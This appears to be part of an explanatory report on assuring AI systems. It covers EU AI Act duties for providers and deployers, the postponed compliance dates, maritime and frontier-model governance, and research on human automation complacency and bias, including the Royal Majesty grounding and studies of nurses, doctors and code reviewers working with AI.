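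Bach's grouping is more useful for assigning duties because it separates Bob from Ingrid. Both are first-hand stakeholders, but Bob is a passenger and Ingrid has a checklist to follow. The grouping still puts developers together with regulators, who must be free to reject what developers build. The earlier grouping has a similar flaw, since a regulator who expects the ferry to succeed is badly placed to stop it from sailing.

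Bach also writes that doctors are not directly affected when an AI system makes an error. They may still have to answer for the medical harm. *Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument that software developers and clinicians should share responsibility when a medical AI system contributes to harm.

Other organisations divide people into more groups. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard IEEE P7001, which defines testable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups. A system could then be transparent enough for an accident investigator, who can read its logs, but not for a passenger.

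### A patient, a doctor and a developer

Suppose a hospital in the European Union uses a program that marks suspicious spots on chest scans. The developer has tested it only on adults. In the instructions, the developer tells doctors to examine each scan themselves before they look at the program's marks.

The EU's main law on the subject is the AI Act of 2024, which sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices. The scan program is high-risk under Annex I if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The developer is the "provider" because it puts the program on the market, and the hospital is the "deployer" because it uses the program.

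**The developer** must design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer, called the "provider", to enable the people overseeing the program to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, defined there as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

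The provider can build oversight measures into the system, leave them to the deployer, or do both. For example, the scan program could hide its marks until the doctor has recorded her own findings, or the provider could write in the instructions that she should record them first. An instruction is much easier to skip than a step the program enforces, but the Act permits either as long as the measures suit the risk and the setting.

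Developers of medical devices already work under detailed rules. McGarry and colleagues held four one-hour interviews, two with a software specialist at a regulator and two with three employees of an international manufacturer. A developer first states what the device is for, and the device's risk class depends on that statement. The specialist warned that a company claiming to monitor every aspect of diabetes would need 20 years to collect the evidence. The developer must then follow recognised ISO standards, documenting every design decision and assessing its risks. In the United States and Canada, the regulator certifies devices before sale. In the EU and the United Kingdom, approved private or public bodies do this, and regulators concentrate on what happens after sale.

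Four interviews are too few to describe an industry, but they show that "mechanism" can mean very different things for a developer. Ingrid's main mechanism takes ninety seconds, while a device manufacturer's takes years and requires a quality department.

**The hospital** must use the program according to its instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the program and keep the automatic logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose.

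Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and a doctor notices that the program now misses spots she can see herself. If the hospital has reason to think the program may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the program for the time being and promptly inform the national market surveillance authority and either the developer or the distributor. After a serious incident, it must tell the developer immediately, and then the authority. The developer has to monitor its product after sale, and it needs these reports because it can't see the scans.

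**The doctor** has no duty of her own under Article 26 if she is an employee, because the hospital is the deployer. She must follow her employer's procedures, her professional code and the general law on medical negligence. For her, following the mechanisms means reading each scan before looking at the marks, not using the program on a child, and reporting the missed spots. Much of this belongs to Scott's normative pillar, and a hospital with weak norms could appoint an overseer as required while its doctors accept the marks without checking them.

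**The patient** has no rules to follow. She can mention an earlier scan or ask for a second opinion, but she can't test the program. The AI Act may not require the hospital to tell her about the program. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. That list includes emergency triage systems, but an ordinary diagnostic device is high-risk through Annex I. Other laws on consent or data protection may still require the hospital to tell her, and if it doesn't, she can only trust the hospital.

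*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that authorities will find the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. A developer can warn doctors about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how much time they have for each scan. The duty to give overseers "the necessary support" could cover staffing, and regulators should interpret it that way, because a tired doctor may know about automation bias and still accept the system's marks.

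A similar gap can exist between the developer and its suppliers. The 2026 amendments to the Act, as published on EUR-Lex, require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of AI models or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. This requirement does not apply to suppliers who publish free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. These agreements resemble the assurance contracts that DNV recommends.

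### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as recruitment or credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

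Some papers published in 2026 still give the original dates. Those dates also appear in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the change. The scan program's developer and the hospital have until August 2028 to comply. Until then they must still follow medical device law, which the Omnibus did not suspend.

One duty already applies to both. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and the article explicitly says they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified this change mainly by the burden on smaller companies. It makes the stricter requirement in Article 26 more important, because from 2028 the hospital will have to assign oversight of the scan program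 to competent people.

The Commission could still narrow the AI Act's design rules for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, and it can limit the Act's overlapping requirements in those areas. According to the text on EUR-Lex, this power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the developer's duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's under Article 26.

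Older systems get a further exemption. A developer that lawfully sells the first copy of a program before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a program in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the AI Act. The exemption also gives developers some reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. McGarry and colleagues found that professionals do not fully agree on when a software change is substantial.

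They also worried that the draft Act might treat changes in a program that keeps learning as no modification at all, but the exemption covers only changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment. For example, a scan program could have permission to adjust its threshold within set limits, but not to start reading children's scans.

National market surveillance authorities will check most high-risk systems in use. For medical devices, approved assessment bodies must include the requirements of Article 14 in their pre-sale assessment. A company that breaks its duties as a provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is lower for small companies.

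### The ferry is mostly somewhere else

Ingrid's employer may never have to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act. Marine equipment is listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that section. Lawmakers are supposed to add the Act's requirements to the rules for each kind of product instead. The Omnibus moved machinery to the same section, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

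Under the Omnibus, member states may now allow companies to test AI systems in Section B products under real conditions, if the company and the competent authority first agree on a test plan. Ferry trials could take place under such a plan, including the 300 kayak crossings.

The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, makes the rules for shipping. Its code for autonomous ships sets goals for matters such as navigation, remote operation and safe fallback states. Under the timetable its safety committee agreed in June 2025, a voluntary code comes in 2026 and a mandatory one takes effect on 1 January 2032. The country whose flag a ship flies is responsible for checking the ship.

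The code is written for cargo ships, and the treaty behind it mainly concerns international voyages. A small passenger ferry that crosses a city canal is therefore subject to national law, and its operator must meet the conditions that the national shipping authority attaches to its permit. Those conditions could include the sensor reading. If they don't, the reading is only a company rule, which the company can drop at any time.

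### Standards that the law depends on

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without specifying how many alarms a doctor can handle or how quickly the stop button must work. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply such details. Authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards meets the legal requirements they cover. Providers can use another method, but then they must show that it meets those requirements.

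These standards are late, which the European Parliament and Council gave as a reason for the Omnibus, along with the slow creation of national authorities. The delay also affects who checks a product. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, according to EUR-Lex, they can do this only if harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, also cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the product. The Commission must publish guidance for makers of Annex I systems by 1 August 2027, a year before their duties begin.

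Companies can already adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits, and it suits organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. It is voluntary, though a customer can demand it. Independent certification bodies audit companies that want a certificate, usually with a full audit every three years and shorter ones in between.

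ISO/IEC 42001 fills part of the gap that DNV left when it excluded management systems from its recommended practice. An auditor could ask the ferry company who makes sure that operators read the sensor, and what happened the last time somebody didn't. But the certificate covers the company's management, so it isn't evidence that the camera program detects kayaks. The standard is also not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

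### Rules for the largest developers

A hospital's program may be built on a general-purpose model from a company the hospital has no dealings with. Rules for developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, are newer than product law and are partly legal duties and partly promises.

| Instrument | Who must do what | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Developers notify the Commission of such models, and assess and reduce their systemic risks | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
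| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state | Registration from November 2026, law in effect on 1 January 2027 | A state oversight office, with the attorney general able to sue |
| White House accord | Six technology companies set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed on 29 September 2026 | The auditors, without legal enforcement |
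| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | The evaluators, without legal enforcement |

The EU rules have the firmest basis. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers had to comply during the first year, but the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. Most of the relevant developers signed a code of practice on how to meet them. Enforcement has been possible since August 2026, so developers now have a self-interested reason to follow the code as they had promised.

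The White House accord has no such backing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Scott describes the normative pillar in almost the same terms. Moral obligation can be strong in a profession whose members share standards and notice when a colleague breaks them. It is probably weaker among six competitors, since each can gain by interpreting the accord more loosely than the others. An external auditor helps only if the company gives it access and lets it publish unwelcome findings.

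Embedded evaluators could provide more of that access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to using them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike someone who only tests the finished model, an evaluator who works inside a company can see whether staff follow a safety procedure in their daily work. But the company can also end the evaluator's access. A contract that guaranteed evaluators access for a fixed period and the right to report to a regulator would make the pledge much harder to break quietly.

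## Why do people stop checking systems they trust?

A rule can require Ingrid to read the visibility sensor before every departure, but it can't make her pay attention to the number. People who supervise a reliable system tend to watch it less closely over time, often without deciding to. Psychologists described this pattern in pilots and plant operators decades ago. More recently, researchers have studied nurses, doctors and programmers who work with AI.

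### How reliability discourages checking

Suppose the ferry's operators must also test its emergency brake before each departure, and the brake is faulty once in 10,000 departures. An operator who supervises 4,400 crossings a year finds a fault about once every two years and three months. Her other tests find nothing, and skipping one of them only gets her to her next task sooner. She comes to see the test as pointless, even if it takes so little time that it would be worth doing at a much lower fault rate.

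Her attention then moves to passengers who call and a colleague who needs help with a second ferry, because somebody complains if she neglects them, while nobody complains about the brake test. She begins to glance at the result while talking, and after some months she records a pass without checking because the brake always passes.

Operators also lose skill when a system does the work for them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. An operator who no longer steers gets worse at steering, and when she has to take over, something is already wrong and she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing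 happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

The operator is therefore out of practice and not looking when a fault occurs. More reliable equipment makes her less prepared. If engineers reduced brake faults to one in 100,000 departures, she would find one about every 23 years, and many operators would retire without seeing one. The ferry would still be safer overall, but Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

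Doctors may lose skill quickly after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. The researchers didn't measure trust or whether doctors had skipped any step.

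### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely when it has usually worked. Automation bias is favouring such a system's output over contrary information. For example, Jonas and Lars are operators who use a program that labels objects in camera images. Jonas is complacent if he doesn't look at the images in fog and misses a kayak. Lars shows automation bias if he looks at the images, sees a dark shape and accepts the program's label "wave". A rule that makes operators look at the images could help Jonas but not Lars, who already looks at them.

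*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the classic experiments. In one of them (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had the gauges to watch did much better, so the problem lay in how people divided their attention between tasks.

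Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students for automation bias in a simpler flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced important events. They responded to 59 percent of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid responded to 97 percent. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students using it followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were accurate.

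Both experiments measured monitoring and reliance, but neither established that trust caused the lapses. A volunteer might have neglected the gauges because she trusted the automation or because the steering kept her busy. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias both involve attention and affect experts as well as beginners. They also described people who looked at information that contradicted the automation and followed the automation anyway.

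### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

People can come to rely too much on a machine without long experience of it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

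*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly. This surprised the researchers, because people in earlier simulations had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed it even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

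The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several objections that the researchers themselves raised. Participants may have followed the robot because they sensed no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do.

Following the robot wasn't obviously foolish either, since it led participants away from smoke and a building can have exits that visitors don't know about. The sample is also small. If 13 people see a robot fail and all 13 follow it, up to about 21 percent of similar people might still refuse, at the 95 percent confidence level used for Jonas's trips. The experiment is poor evidence for complacency because it measured reliance in a single encounter, so nobody had time to get used to a reliable robot. It does show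 that a few visible mistakes may not be enough to make people cautious.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The weather was clear, and the ship's officers believed they were about 17 miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the previous day.

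About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading. This method, called dead reckoning, did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The receiver, which was in the chart room behind the main console, chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the change, so it kept steering by the estimated position.

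The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead reckoning. But both calculations now used the same speed and heading, so they agreed even though both were wrong. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS. They had other ways to discover the error.

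| Cross-check | What the officers did | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the GPS status | Copied the coordinates without noticing "SOL" and "DR" | The receiver had lost its satellite position |
| Compare GPS with Loran-C, a system that uses radio stations on land | Treated Loran-C as a backup and made no effective comparison | A gap that eventually grew to about 17 miles |
| Set the depth alarm to 3 metres | Left it at 0, the harbour setting | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
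| Identify the first buoy of the shipping lane by eye | Accepted a radar target that appeared where they expected it | Probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one |
| Report a missing buoy to the captain | The second officer said he had seen the next buoy, though he had not | The captain would have had a reason to investigate |
| Use the radar's 12-mile range | The second officer reduced it to 6 miles | Nantucket Island |
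| Follow up the lookouts' reports | The second officer acknowledged red lights and discoloured water but did nothing | The nearest flashing red light on the chart marked the shoal ahead |

The Loran-C comparison would have worked best if the officers had repeated it. The error reached 17 miles over about 33 and a half hours, or roughly half a mile per hour. Near Bermuda the two systems normally differed by up to a mile, so one comparison in the first hour would have shown nothing unusual. If the drift was steady, the gap would have been about 5 miles after ten hours and 14 miles by five o'clock on the second afternoon. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at that hour and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship's position. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

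The officers' failure to read the status letters is consistent with complacency. The NTSB suggested that, after about three and a half years of reliable service from the GPS, they may have thought they did not need a second source of position. The second officer's response to the lookouts fits automation bias, because he preferred the map on his screen to contrary information. He said he had reported seeing the buoy, which he had not seen, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

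The NTSB blamed the company's training, the design of the bridge equipment and weak international standards as well as the officers. The GPS receiver could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected one. The company's written instructions required frequent position checks but didn't specify a method, so an officer could follow them while checking the GPS only against itself. Comparing two independent sources was a matter of good seamanship, the sort of unwritten practice that Glomsrud and Bach include among assurance mechanisms. The ship had DNV's highest classification for her construction, but classification did not have to cover navigation equipment.

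Unlike the laboratory studies, this investigation documents skipped procedures directly. It can't show how often other crews skip the same checks without running aground.

### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment there that tested whether people can recover when an AI prediction is wrong. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

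*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods scored participants on how well their concern separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones.

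A drop of more than 100 percent means that a nurse worries more about stable patients than about emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI she rates her concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60 percent would widen the gap to 4.8. A drop of 100 percent would close it, so she couldn't tell the two kinds of patient apart. A drop of 120 percent would turn it into −0.6, and she would worry slightly more about the stable patients.

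The algorithm did worst on some cases that nurses found easy when they worked alone, so the nurses should have been able to correct it. They mostly didn't, and the notes helped very little. Participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data didn't support it. A follow-up analysis by Morey and colleagues suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. Morey and colleagues don't think that laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI explains why participants followed it.

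If that is right, this is automation bias without complacency. The study measured reliance, through changes in the ratings, but not trust. There was no procedure to skip because all the data were on the screen. Requiring nurses to look at the vital signs before responding would not have prevented these errors.

Most participants were undergraduates, and only 12 were licensed nurses. They rated cases on a screen and could not walk over to a patient or ask a colleague. They also lacked months of experience with the tool, which might have taught them its weaknesses or made them rely on it more. The researchers advocate their own method of testing people and AI together, so they have some interest in the result. But they compared people using the AI with the same kind of participants working without it, which is stronger evidence than most studies of overtrust provide.

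Qualified doctors can also trust AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73 percent, and the others about 85 percent.

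This trial also measured reliance, which the researchers inferred from the scores. The comparison group received correct suggestions, so the 12-point difference shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show whether doctors with a sometimes faulty tool do worse than doctors with none. The nurse study could make that kind of comparison because it included people working alone.

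### Who still reads the code?

Many programmers now use coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. An agent may ask for permission before each action, or the user can let it proceed without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

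These figures show people dropping a check, although usually one that no rule required. Reliability may have taught them to stop approving each step, but the figures fit equally well with people learning to watch the overall work and intervene when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. Users who dislike supervising agents may also have stopped using them early, leaving a more trusting group.

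The next check comes when the code is finished and a programmer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. They roughly doubled it in ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

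| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the company's total volume of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. Of every 100 earlier pull requests, 11 had no human review. If the percentages and the growth cover about the same period, there were later 310 pull requests for each earlier 100, and 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as before. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total, but it grew much more slowly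 than the number of pull requests.

The number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A careful reviewer may find nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the work. But if reviewers had read everything as closely as before, they would probably have written more comments.

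He and colleagues measured human review of code directly, which few studies do. They didn't measure trust, but their results suggest that workload mattered more. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to receive a human review than the others. After adjusting for size, they received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers who trusted AI code blindly would be unlikely to treat it this way. The company had also begun to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline in human review resulted from a change in the company's rules.

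At the company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures do not capture security holes, outages or code that nobody will understand in two years. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, so it may not be typical.

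Other data on code review are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable AI involvement.

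In open-source projects, where programmers often work without colleagues, checks can be even rarer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got these changes merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This again measures missing review rather than trust, and some of the projects may never have required a review.

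By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although all five agents' work merged faster. It may have merged faster only because agents get smaller, clearer tasks. Comments per pull request can also rise while comments per line fall. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If each received one comment, the rate would fall from 29 to 16 comments per thousand lines. That would mean less checking only if the extra lines needed reading.

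### When checking less is reasonable

People can also lose a great deal by trusting a system too little. In the nurse study, nurses did 60 percent better with the best predictions and 108 percent worse with the worst, taking the middle of each range. If a tool gave the best predictions 95 times in 100 and the worst five times, nurses would do about 52 percent better on average than without it. They would do as well with the tool as without it if about 64 predictions in 100 were good. A hospital that refused the tool because of the five bad predictions would lose the benefit of the other 95. But AI Frontiers warns that averages can hide rare disasters, so the hospital would want to know whether those five patients were the ones in most danger.

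False alarms can teach people to ignore a system that is sometimes right. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how nurses tire of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when the alerts keep interrupting them over patients who are clearly not at risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the system detects 18 of them but also gives a false alert for 10 percent of the rest. That makes 98 false alerts and 18 true ones. A nurse who ignored every alert would be right 84 percent of the time but would miss the 18 patients the system had detected. The same happens with fire alarms. Georgia Tech notes that people often stay in a building when the alarm sounds, which is why its researchers wanted robots to guide them out.

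Skipping a check can also be the best use of limited time. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that researchers too readily accuse operators of complacency. An operator who rarely looks at a reliable gauge is complacent only if she looks less often than she should, given everything else she has to watch. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults.

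His argument applies to the code reviewers. Say one of them has two hours and 20 pull requests, and a careful review takes 15 minutes, so she can review eight properly. If eight of them change how the company charges its customers and the other twelve fix spelling in the help pages, she should review the billing changes and leave the rest. Spending six minutes on each of the 20 would be worse, because she might not understand any of the difficult ones.

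But if she clicks "approve" on the other twelve, her colleagues will think somebody has read them. She may also have misjudged which ones were harmless. People are often wrong about how an AI tool affects their work. In a METR study that AI Frontiers cites, software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster. She would do better to mark the twelve as unread, so the company can decide whether to accept them, find another reviewer or slow down.

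Workload is a much weaker excuse for the officers of the Royal Majesty, who did not compare the GPS with Loran-C. The sea was calm, and the second officer was rested and had two lookouts to help him. He already went to the chart room every hour to copy down the incorrect GPS position, and he could have compared it with the Loran-C position there.

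## What helps people keep trust tied to the evidence?

The second officer of the Royal Majesty might have compared the GPS with Loran-C if he had known more about how a GPS can fail, or if the logbook had required him to record the Loran-C position. The first remedy is meant to correct what people believe about a system, while the second changes what they do, whatever they believe.

Research has concentrated on users' beliefs. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed articles from 2012 to mid-2022. About half of the articles covered ways to make systems more transparent, mostly explanations or confidence scores. About a fifth covered ways to influence how users think, such as training, reminders or enforced delays.

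| Remedy | How it should work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each output | The user compares the system's reasons with what she knows | Reading time |
| Show how confident the system is | The user saves her effort for the doubtful cases | Testing whether the displayed figures are right |
| Delay or withhold the advice | The user thinks about the case before the advice can sway her | Time on every case, including the easy ones |
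| Train people on the system's failures | The user learns where it goes wrong | Simulator or classroom time, with refreshers |
| Require a second check | Another person catches what the first one missed | That person's time |

### Explaining the output

A good explanation lets a user catch mistakes. For example, a program that marks a tumour on a scan might also highlight the part of the image it based the mark on. If that part is a rib, a doctor can dismiss the mark. Explanations should therefore make people accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

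By contrast, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their experiments, which Mehrotra and colleagues include in their review, used classification and question-answering tasks. This kind of effect can look like an improvement. As an invented example, suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI system, and anyone who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer.

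| | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | Right answers if the AI is right 80 times | Right answers if the AI is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 75% | 50% | 70 | 60 |
| With explanations | 90% | 70% | 78 | 54 |

With the better system, explanations raise the score by 8 points, because most of the advice that people now accept is correct. But people have become worse at telling good advice from bad, and the gap between their acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 25 to 20 points. With the worse system, the same change in behaviour means they get 6 fewer answers right. The explanations would look like a success in an experiment that used only the better system. Researchers therefore need to report how often people accept wrong advice, as well as their total score.

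Wang and Yin tested several kinds of explanation in prediction tasks, and only some improved the match between people's trust and the system's performance. Bansal and colleagues tried adaptive explanations, which appear only when the AI is fairly confident. Leaving out the explanation is meant to keep users from trusting a doubtful answer too much. Mehrotra and colleagues count this as effective, but it can work only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

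The highlighted notes in the Ohio State experiment were a simple kind of explanation, and they did little to help nurses resist wrong predictions. Language models could make the problem worse, because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A reader who doesn't know enough to test the reasons can only judge how well they are written, as Bob did with Carol's account of the ferry.

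### Showing when the system is unsure

A confidence score shows the user the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that such scores are a simple and effective way to calibrate trust. They also found that the benefit depends largely on whether the person has knowledge the AI lacks.

Displaying a program's confidence improves accuracy only if the operator can do better than the program when its confidence is low. Suppose a ferry's camera program is right on 90 percent of clear trips and 60 percent of foggy ones. On 60 trips, ten of them foggy, an operator who always follows the program can expect 45 correct readings in clear weather and 6 in fog, for a total of 51. If a display shows her the program's confidence, she can use her own judgement whenever it drops to 60 percent. Her total rises to 53 if she can read the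 water correctly on 8 of the 10 foggy trips, but stays at 51 if she sees only the same blurred images as the program and also gets 6 right.

Her trust is equally well calibrated in both cases, but her decisions improve only in the first. In the second, she needs an alternative to guessing, such as slowing the ferry. A display of uncertainty is therefore most useful alongside a rule for what the operator should do when the system is unsure.

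The display can also be wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that the confidence scores of machine-learning programs do not always match their accuracy. If the camera program reported 90 percent confidence in fog as well, an operator who relied on the display would overtrust the program by 30 points on the trips where she most needed a warning. The company would have to compare the scores with actual results in each kind of weather, and repeat the comparison after every software update.

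Some systems communicate their limits without using numbers. In one experiment, an AI agent said that it did not know the solution and handed control back to the person. This helped people notice flaws in its reasoning and adjust their trust quickly. Other researchers used a lemon smell in a simulated automated car when its reliability dropped and a lavender smell when it rose, and reported that this also helped.

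In a driving experiment, warnings about the traffic situation lowered the trust of drivers who trusted the car too much and raised the trust of those who trusted it too little. The warnings shortened the periods of mismatched trust by about 40 percent on average, which is one of the few effect sizes in the review. Whether this makes a journey safer depends on what happens during the mismatched periods that remain.

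### Making people think before they see the advice

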